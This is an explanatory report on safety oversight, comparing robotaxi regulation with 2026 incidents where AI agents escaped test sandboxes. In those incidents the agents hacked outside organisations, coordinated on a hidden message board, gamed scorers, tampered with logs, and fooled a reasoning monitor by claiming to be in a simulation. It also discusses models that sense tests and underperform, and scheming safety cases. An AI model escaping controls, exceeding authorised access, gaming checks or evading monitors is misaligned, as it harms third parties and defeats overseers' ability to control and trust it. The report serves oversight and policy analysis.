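Opponents of early rules argue that nobody yet knows what to require. Marc Scribner, an analyst at the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, says there is no agreement on the right performance standard or how to test it. He is quoted in *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026), an article in the foundation's magazine.

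The federal rule on warning devices for broken-down trucks is good evidence that regulations can outlast the technology they were written for. It requires someone to place the devices on the road around the truck, which is impossible when nobody is on board. In 2023, Aurora and Waymo asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, and submitted studies in which drivers reacted similarly to both. The government refused. Aurora obtained a waiver only in October 2025, after going to court, and had to renew it every three months. Regulators announced wider permission in autumn 2026.

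But that rule required a piece of equipment that a person was expected to put in place. A rule requiring that approaching drivers be able to see a stopped truck from a certain distance would have allowed the beacons from the start. A safety case is even more flexible, because the company proposes its own evidence, and Scribner calls the truck bill's use of one a strong step in the right direction. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether anyone outside the company has to read the safety case. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the SELF DRIVE draft did not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reports.

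The other argument against prior approval is that delay causes deaths. Waymo's crash figures imply about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had. If an approval process kept such a fleet from driving 100 million miles, and people drove those miles instead, there would be about 310 more injury crashes.

However, the calculation depends on a record that Waymo took years to build. A company asking to launch its first driverless cars has no such record, and its cars may drive worse than humans. Approving cars in stages would reduce the harm from delay. A regulator could examine a small first fleet closely, let it grow as evidence accumulated, and require a new review only for major changes.

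Companies also disagree about regulation. Truck developers welcomed the prospect of a single national standard, and Bauranov says Waymo's chief executive has expressed support for government rules, while Tesla resists outside oversight. Bauranov also points out that aircraft manufacturers asked for federal safety standards in the 1920s because people would not buy tickets if they associated flying with death. The accident rate in the 1930s was about a tenth of the previous decade's. Better aircraft probably explain much of that drop, but the rules did not stop the industry from growing.

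Supporters of outside review reply that, without it, the companies control the evidence that would show whether rules are needed. The companies hold the records of mileage, near misses and test failures, and they write the account of each crash. If regulators wait for proof of a problem before demanding this information, somebody may be hurt first.

Prior approval alone does not solve this. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX before it carried passengers, but Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the flight control software involved in two crashes that killed 346 people. An approving authority needs to see the raw test results and be able to penalize anyone who hides them. The UK's Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information about an automated vehicle, and senior managers can be personally liable. In the United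 States, NHTSA could get better evidence without an approval system by collecting mileage data, extending its reporting order to serious near misses, and refusing to keep crash accounts confidential unless a company shows that they contain a trade secret.

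## Unauthorised intrusions during AI companies' tests in 2026

AI developers, like robotaxi companies, supply most of the public evidence about their own accidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself, for example by writing and running code. The tests measured hacking skill, so OpenAI and Anthropic ran the models without some of the safeguards used in the public versions. They relied on sandboxes, isolated computing environments, to keep the agents off the internet.

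### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and data, to look for solutions to a hacking test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and offline. By 26 May one had reached the internet, and the agents went on to use the service as a message board to share what they had found.

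In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed that the agents were using a message board and accessing the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service, and security staff opened an incident the next day. The people leading the response did not know about the message board. They blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers, and from 13 July they also attacked OpenAI's own network, where they gained full control of a research cluster.

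Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, an OpenAI security alert picked up unusual activity involving internal credentials. Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

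Someone at OpenAI had seen the isolation fail in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. The observation never reached the people who restarted the tests in July, much as Cruise's crisis team did not hear what its contractors had seen. The people restarting the tests repaired a crashed service and had no reason to ask why agents that should have been working alone were exchanging messages.

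OpenAI also had monitoring software that scanned the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight during the investigation. An alert helps only if the person who receives it can stop the test.

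### Anthropic's breaches

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes unauthorised access to three organisations. The testing company Irregular had built the test environments. Each test required a version of Anthropic's model Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and said neither company had known about the open connection.

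In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public site for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into a third company but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

Six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched had led to these breaches. The search missed a fourth breach, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had caused in January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million records and found the same four incidents but no others as severe. This is reassuring but not conclusive,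 since a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four known ones 1 time in 16.

### Missing safeguards and slow detection

| Case | Safeguard assumed | Why it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Sandboxes that kept agents offline and apart | Agents exploited flaws in a shared internal service, and monitors did not cover the tests |
| Anthropic, four incidents | Test environments without internet access | A misconfiguration left the connection open |
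| Meta | Test environment isolated from the internet | A misconfiguration involving Irregular |

In June, OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

| Case | Intrusion began | Who noticed | Time to detection by the developer | From detection to disclosure |
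|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 20 July | 9 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic, three organisations | April (earliest) | Anthropic on 24 July | About 3 months | 6 days |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic in August | About 7 months | Under 6 weeks |
| OpenAI and Medicare | June | OpenAI learned in August | About 2 months | Under 6 weeks (to the government) |

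In the first three rows, the developer took much longer to notice the intrusion than to disclose it. The victims were often no better at noticing intrusions. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected anything.

A competitor's accident prompted Anthropic's review. The company calls the review proactive, which is fair only in the sense that no victim had complained. In a letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar objected that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches.

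Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) largely supports the objection. The company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Sampling can catch frequent lapses, like those in Uber's unchecked videos, but is a poor way to find 6 runs among 141,006. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including at least one of the six, and a sample of one run in ten a 47% chance.

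Checking the safeguard directly would have been far easier. Before testing began, a single attempt to reach an outside website from inside the environment would have shown that the connection was open. Thousands of runs without an incident showed only that the models had not yet used the connection to do harm.

OpenAI's case is different because the company says it had tested and validated its sandbox. Its agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI had some evidence at first that the sandbox would contain them, but it kept relying on the sandbox after staff had seen it fail.

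### The shared contractor

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI compromised outside organisations during testing with Irregular. The developers pointed to a misconfiguration. Irregular said that no model had escaped from a sandbox or done anything sophisticated, and that it had no open issues.

All four Anthropic incidents occurred in tests run by the same partner. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI said its case at Irregular was separate from the Hugging Face attack. That attack began on OpenAI's own infrastructure, so a better contractor would not have prevented it.

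Irregular is a plausible common cause of the other cases. Each developer might have regarded an outside specialist as an extra layer of protection, but a mistake by the specialist they shared could affect all three. However, Irregular could have made a different error in each environment, so the cases may not share a single fault. Irregular was not solely at fault either. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that either it or Irregular could have checked the connection or read the records sooner.

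Anthropic had begun a large security effort in April, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic says the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Security staff had concentrated on protecting Anthropic's own systems from attack. A sandbox full of fictional companies held an agent capable of attacking other people's computers, but the sandbox looked harmless because it contained nothing worth stealing.

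### Misconfiguration and model behaviour

In July, Anthropic described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). Claude had been told something false about its surroundings and had repeatedly written that the systems it found were part of a simulation.

By September, Anthropic had conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude had written. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the original test, with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributed this to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing the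 task.

The research model had stopped in the original test, but it continued its attack in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model attacked much less often.

In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Mythos 5's behaviour was a problem even though the network worked as planned. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). ComplexDiscovery reports that AISI found no resulting harm and no escape from its sandbox.

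Both explanations pass Hopkins's "but-for" test. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been offline, as intended. Most of the damage would also have been prevented if Claude had stopped at the first good evidence that a system was real. The false statement in the instructions connects the two explanations, because it failed to keep Claude offline and gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as fictional. Anthropic now tells partners to write such limits as rules ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment.

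Impossible tasks had a similar role. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. In two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude turned to real systems after it failed to reach its fictional target. Noticing that some tasks might have no legitimate solution did not require either company to foresee a particular attack.

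Earlier decisions also shaped the models' behaviour. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, and the model may learn to get those rewards by cheating. OpenAI found that one training run had rewarded increasingly complex cheating, which may have made the Hugging Face model more likely to use such techniques. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments in a review that began in April, and later found that human reviewers had dismissed some valid warnings as false alarms. It then deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments, and in simulations the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations.

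This experiment shows that bad training can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the summer's incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Blaming the model does not explain how it acquired its habits, which may have come partly from a training environment that a reviewer approved months earlier.

### What outsiders examined

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents in the Hugging Face attack and published their findings in August. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the message board, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

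OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). Three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. In their statement on redactions, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their report is therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did that week, but much weaker evidence about the company, because the warning in late May and the alert on 19 July fall outside the period. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of those two events.

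Anthropic is likewise the source of the dates and explanations for its incidents, except in the AISI case. It has agreed to give METR eight weeks, with a possible extension, as well as access to records from outside the period of the incidents and permission to question employees. These terms are better than OpenAI's. METR's November report covers the speed of Anthropic's AI research and is separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

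Another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had narrower terms. It drew only on Anthropic's own risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the result but did neither. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. With such a log, OpenAI's security staff would have had records to check in July.

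### Pauses and new controls

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. It resumed them after adding software that blocks an agent's attempt to leave its environment, ends the test and alerts a person. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of that training was still on hold at the end of August. Partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now keep those models offline by default, verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, and monitor the agents live.

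According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run for longer. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in all training and tests that give those models access to tools. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It has also set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. These rules address the weakness of early July more directly than a stronger sandbox would.

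Some of the new checks have weaknesses. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the old incidents, the live blocking system caught them reliably. But a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 breach because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. The same faulty reasoning was therefore a common cause of the model's error and the monitor's failure to catch it.

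### Whether the measures worked

OpenAI's measures did not prevent another lapse in September, when one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident, paused training of its most capable models again, and resumed on 1 October after 11 days. During the pause it sent teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

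OpenAI said it had fixed these weaknesses. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not mean that no route exists. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found a flaw that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. That suggests its search of old records was thorough, but also that its early disclosures had covered only a small part of the problem.

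Anthropic published more encouraging results on 24 November from Siren, a new test that places models in more than 1,700 scenarios, each with a deliberate hole in the sandbox and something tempting outside. The newest models misused what they found in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% and 25.8% for two earlier models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026). Describing the sandbox and giving the model six explicit rules reduced attempts to leave by 68% to 96%, which supports the new requirement to state what is out of bounds.

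Anthropic cautions that these rates do not predict behaviour in real use and that it cannot fully explain the improvement. The models often suspected they were being tested, Sonnet 5.5 in 67% of scenarios. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they suspect a test.

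A model that suspects it is being tested could behave better or worse than it otherwise would. It may avoid what looks like a trap, but when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Data from ordinary work would be better evidence, such as an independent count of how often live monitors had to stop an agent from leaving its sandbox.

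## Which lessons apply to general-purpose AI

Uber's unchecked videos and the open connection in Anthropic's tests were weaknesses that nobody examined because nothing had visibly gone wrong. Such parallels are easy to find but do not prove that lessons from cars apply to general-purpose AI models, which write text and code and carry out tasks on almost any subject.

### Cummings's five lessons

Missy Cummings had spent 20 years designing and testing uncrewed systems when she agreed in late 2021 to become NHTSA's senior safety adviser. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, written in 2023, she draws five lessons from that work and extends them to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots:

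1. Human error in operating a vehicle gives way to human error in coding it.
2. People cannot easily predict how AI will fail.
3. Estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgement under uncertainty.
4. Maintaining an AI system is as important as creating it.
5. AI has effects on the wider systems around it.

Cummings argues that coding errors are harder to deal with than drivers' errors because they are latent. This is close to Reason's view, and it applies to AI companies, where a reviewer can approve a bad training environment months before a model misbehaves. But "coding" is too narrow, since many of the decisions behind the Tempe and San Francisco crashes concerned staffing and procedures. People also still make operating errors wherever they are involved, as the remote agent in Austin did.

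Her main example of unpredictable failure is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from Tesla owners. She says language models are similarly erratic because changing the word order of a request can change the answer. Her lesson about unpredictability applies to the exact form of a failure, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents set up, but engineers can still look for the impossible tasks and leaky sandboxes that make failures likely. Her figure for rear-end collisions is also outdated. She wrote that self-driving cars had roughly twice the human rate, but in Waymo's later data, its cars had about half the human rate.

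Cummings's example of poor judgement is a Cruise car that stopped halfway through a left turn in June 2022 because it wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn. She wrote that language models "simply cannot cope with a lack of information". That claim is now too strong, because one of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real, although the same model carried on in most reruns. Unreliable judgement may be more dangerous than none, because a few good decisions can persuade people to stop checking.

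The maintenance lesson comes from a Cruise car that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. The car's software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and rejected lidar data that showed the correct position. Language models also go out of date, although many can now search the web. Their safeguards need maintenance too, because a monitor tuned to one model's behavior may miss the next model's.

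As an example of effects on wider systems, Cummings cites 20 Cruise cars that lost their connection to the operations centre and caused a huge traffic jam. The 1,200 agents that shared a message board at OpenAI are a close equivalent. Testing one agent alone would not have shown how they pooled their discoveries.

Cummings compares autonomous vehicles to general-purpose AI because both make statistical guesses from training data. This similarity is the weakest part of her argument, because two systems can share a method and have very different risks. Her lessons about error, maintenance and wider systems do not depend on it, and would apply to any company that builds complicated software and changes it often.

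### How general-purpose AI differs from driving

A robotaxi company can list the streets, speeds and weather that make up its operational design domain, and its software can keep the car within them. A general-purpose model receives requests about anything, often through products that other companies have built. Hazard analysis is therefore much harder to finish, which weakens the case for copying the car industry's methods. But the risk of missing a hazard is greater, because engineers who can overlook a kind of road user in one town will overlook far more in unrestricted use. Developers can recover some of the benefit by limiting particular uses. For example, an agent that can edit files in one folder and cannot reach the internet has something like an operational design domain, provided that software enforces the limit. Limits that depend on the user achieve little, as Tesla's written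 guidance about suitable roads shows.

Crashes are also easier to count than most harms from AI. Researchers could compare Waymo with human drivers because police reports and traffic counts provided a baseline. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the user may become ill weeks later and never connect the two, and there is no agreed human error rate for comparison. An AI company therefore cannot yet make the kind of statistical argument that supports Waymo, but it can count specific events. Anthropic's first search found breaches in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 1 in a million would take three million independent runs without a breach. Computers can complete that many runs far sooner than cars can drive the equivalent miles, but repeated attempts at the same few tasks would not be independent.

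Car companies can test prototypes on a closed track, away from the public. AI companies use new models for their own work, often long before release, and give them access to code and internal networks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise during this internal use, and that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the incident supports it. A permit required only at launch, like those for robotaxis, would come too late. Uber's test programme is a closer comparison, because the Tempe crash also happened during development.

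A fault in an AI model can affect every copy, just as a fault in Waymo's software can affect every car in its fleet. The effects may spread further with AI, because a company may use copies of the same model to do a task, check the result and write the monitoring software. A faulty model can be easier or harder to fix than a faulty car. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for all users at once, as Waymo did with its fleet. But if the developer has published the model's weights, other people can keep running the faulty version, and the developer can't recall it.

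Finally, O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that leading models can distinguish tests from real use with high reliability, and that some adjust their answers to seem less capable or more cooperative. This weakens the analogy more than any other difference, because a car's test results are useful only if the car behaves the same way on the road. In this respect a model is more like the test operator than the car. An operator who knows a supervisor is watching will put the phone away, so the supervisor learns more from unannounced checks during ordinary shifts. AI companies have the same reason to examine records of real work as well as staged tests.

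### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one.

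*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise the team worked from published documents. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone to avoid groupthink. The team then worked out for itself how the model could cause severe harm, and looked for reasons why each of DeepMind's claims might be false. To counter confirmation bias, the reviewers tried to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, as Leveson recommends.

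One of the main objections was that DeepMind assumed ordinary supervision would stop any model without exceptional stealth, but did not say who would review the model's work, how quickly reviewers could intervene or who could shut the model down. Uber relied on its test operators in much the same way.

The reviewers also doubted that ordinary supervision prevents severe harm even when people do the work. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Nobody tried to hide either error. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, since supervisors who miss an honest mistake would probably miss a deliberately hidden one. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was below the $1 billion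 threshold in the reviewers' own definition of severe financial harm.

They also objected that DeepMind relied on product tests without any assurance about the organisation. Good test results do not show that employees will use the version that passed, that the model could not interfere with the testing software, or that managers will keep up supervision when it slows the work. The version matters because an update can introduce unsafe behaviour, as Waymo's did in August 2025 when it led the company's cars to pass stopped school buses.

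Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked the same thing: whether Gemini would notice that it had to change a configuration file. The reviewers considered the results moderate evidence that Gemini could not do these tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked situational awareness more broadly.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to approve Gemini or had written it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for an approval. DeepMind may also have had unpublished records of its oversight. The review therefore shows what a safety case for deployment would need, but does not establish that DeepMind deployed Gemini carelessly. Some of the criticism is about format and compares the document with a method that one reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop. The objection about oversight matters much more, because it would apply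 whatever format DeepMind had used.

### Shared failures among alignment techniques

DeepMind's reviewers worried that an AI company's layers of oversight might all fail together. Dung and Mai examine the same possibility for alignment techniques. They took seven techniques and judged whether each could fail in any of seven conditions:

- Developers are unwilling to accept the technique's cost.
- Models become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
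- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Models collude with each other.
- Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Training rewards answers that people rate highly | 5 |
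| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
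| Iterated amplification | A person splits a task among weaker models, and a new model learns from the result | 2 |

The first three techniques are the cheapest. A company that used all three would appear to have three layers of protection, but any one of five of the seven conditions could defeat them all. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. The only condition that clearly defeats both is a failure to carry good behaviour over to new situations. However, as far as Dung and Mai know, nobody has built debate into a leading general-purpose model.

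These scores are judgements from theory, not measured failure rates, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. A technique with one very likely weakness could be worse than one with five unlikely weaknesses. The scores are also not entirely consistent. Dung and Mai write that models working on parts of a task under iterated amplification may deceive or collude, yet they mark the technique as safe from both problems. Counting both would raise its total from two to four.

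The study also leaves out monitoring, sandboxes and company procedures, so it does not describe a company's full defences. It is most useful for choosing which layer of defence to add next. Blocking a network connection, for example, works regardless of how well the model learned to behave, so it protects against failures that more of the same training would not fix.

### Normalisation of deviance in AI companies

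NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 although engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its boosters fail. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven astronauts. Earlier shuttles had returned safely with eroded seals, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept of normalisation of deviance from this case.

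Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are drifting in the same way. The researchers identify four mechanisms in past disasters and look for each in AI development.

| Mechanism | Example from a disaster | Proposed equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Engineers had to prove that Challenger was unsafe to launch | Staff who want to delay a model have to win the argument against releasing it |
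| False assurance from past success | Shuttles returned safely with damaged seals | Managers treat uneventful releases as evidence that the next model is safe |
| Structural secrecy: divided work keeps information from the people who need it | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant handled faults informally, without reporting them | Safety researchers' concerns do not reach the people who approve releases |
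| Weaker independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the regulator that approved the 737 MAX | Companies write and enforce their own safety policies |

Kroll and colleagues list six similar lessons that they say AI developers have yet to learn. The lessons concern how organisations misjudge risk, reward the wrong things, constantly rush, suppress bad news, mistake safe components for a safe system, and push responsibility down to operators and users. One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department found in a stress test that rising interest rates could badly damage the bank. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later. An AI company could similarly rewrite a safety test that its new model had failed.

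The incidents of 2026 support some of this. The team at OpenAI that noticed agents on the internet in late May did not alert the staff who later restarted the tests, which matches Barkett and colleagues' description of structural secrecy almost exactly. Because the staff who restarted the tests did not know that agents had been on the internet, they could not have grown used to it, so this was not strictly normalisation of deviance. Anthropic's reviewers came closer to that when they dismissed valid warnings about training environments as false alarms, but a few wrong dismissals could also be ordinary mistakes.

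Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies employ large safety teams and discuss their own risks in public more than NASA and Boeing did at a similar stage. They think awareness is not enough while the pressures remain, but they admit that this is hard to verify.

### The problem of hindsight

Both papers argue from organisations that had already suffered a disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. Such cases are useful for learning how a disaster develops, but they are poor evidence of which conditions predict one. Suppose nine in ten ambitious engineering organisations work under production pressure. Even if the pressure had nothing to do with disasters, there would be a 73% chance of finding it in all three cases.

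Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found these mechanisms in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail, which supports their claim that the mechanisms are widespread. But the more common a mechanism is among organisations that never have a disaster, the less it helps predict which organisations will have one. Kroll and colleagues partly address this problem by drawing on research into organisations that have stayed safe while doing dangerous work. These organisations tend to investigate small irregularities, value maintenance, and make clear who is accountable for each decision. But they were also chosen because of their outcomes, so the best evidence would come from comparing similar companies before anyone knew which would have an accident.

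Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof" and propose a test that does not require a disaster, using the successive versions of safety policies that AI companies publish. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information. If its standards are drifting, its revisions should follow competitors' moves and become more permissive.

The test is worth doing, but it may be hard to tell what prompted a change, because a safety incident and a rival's launch can fall in the same month and companies write their own explanations. Researchers could reduce bias by having people rate each revision as stricter or looser without knowing its date or the company. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to suspect normalisation of deviance at AI companies, but it has not been shown. The warning that OpenAI's staff failed to pass on is stronger evidence of a latent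 condition, because it came before the break-in.

### Third-party audits

Kroll and colleagues argue that critics are useful only if they have independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. They cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when others saw the dissent as a formality. The same conditions are a good standard for judging outside scrutiny of AI companies.

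*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which outside experts use confidential information to check a company's safety and security claims. The auditors would examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. The paper sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential material and take less on trust. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

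Audits are best suited to finding safeguards that exist on paper but are hardly used, like Uber's video checks. At an AI company, an auditor could pick several test environments and try to reach the internet from each. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to expire when an important assumption behind it no longer holds, so that a company cannot keep citing an audit of a system it has since changed.

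To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends that they disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also recommends standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, new ways of paying for audits, and a separate body to supervise auditors. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain business from these recommendations, but the conditions would also restrict those organisations.

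The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments complement internal safety processes but do not replace them, because internal teams know their systems best. Anthropic's experience supports this view, since hiring Irregular, a specialist, did not add a second check.

### Embedded evaluators

An auditor who visits once a year may miss what employees tell each other between visits. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR this kind of access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information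 or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

This arrangement could expose warnings that do not reach the right people. If an embedded evaluator at OpenAI had read the late-May observation about the message board, she could have asked in July whether the staff restarting the tests knew about it. To hear about such warnings, evaluators need to talk privately with employees who do not fear the consequences. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees need written rules on what they may tell an evaluator, because cautious employees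 will otherwise say nothing.

Evaluators also differ in how independent they are. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to work as an evaluator and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that also evaluates Anthropic's work, currently needs Anthropic's approval to publish. METR has better terms, but its access still depends on Anthropic's goodwill. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for years may also adopt their assumptions, as happened between Boeing and its regulator, so rotating evaluators regularly would help.

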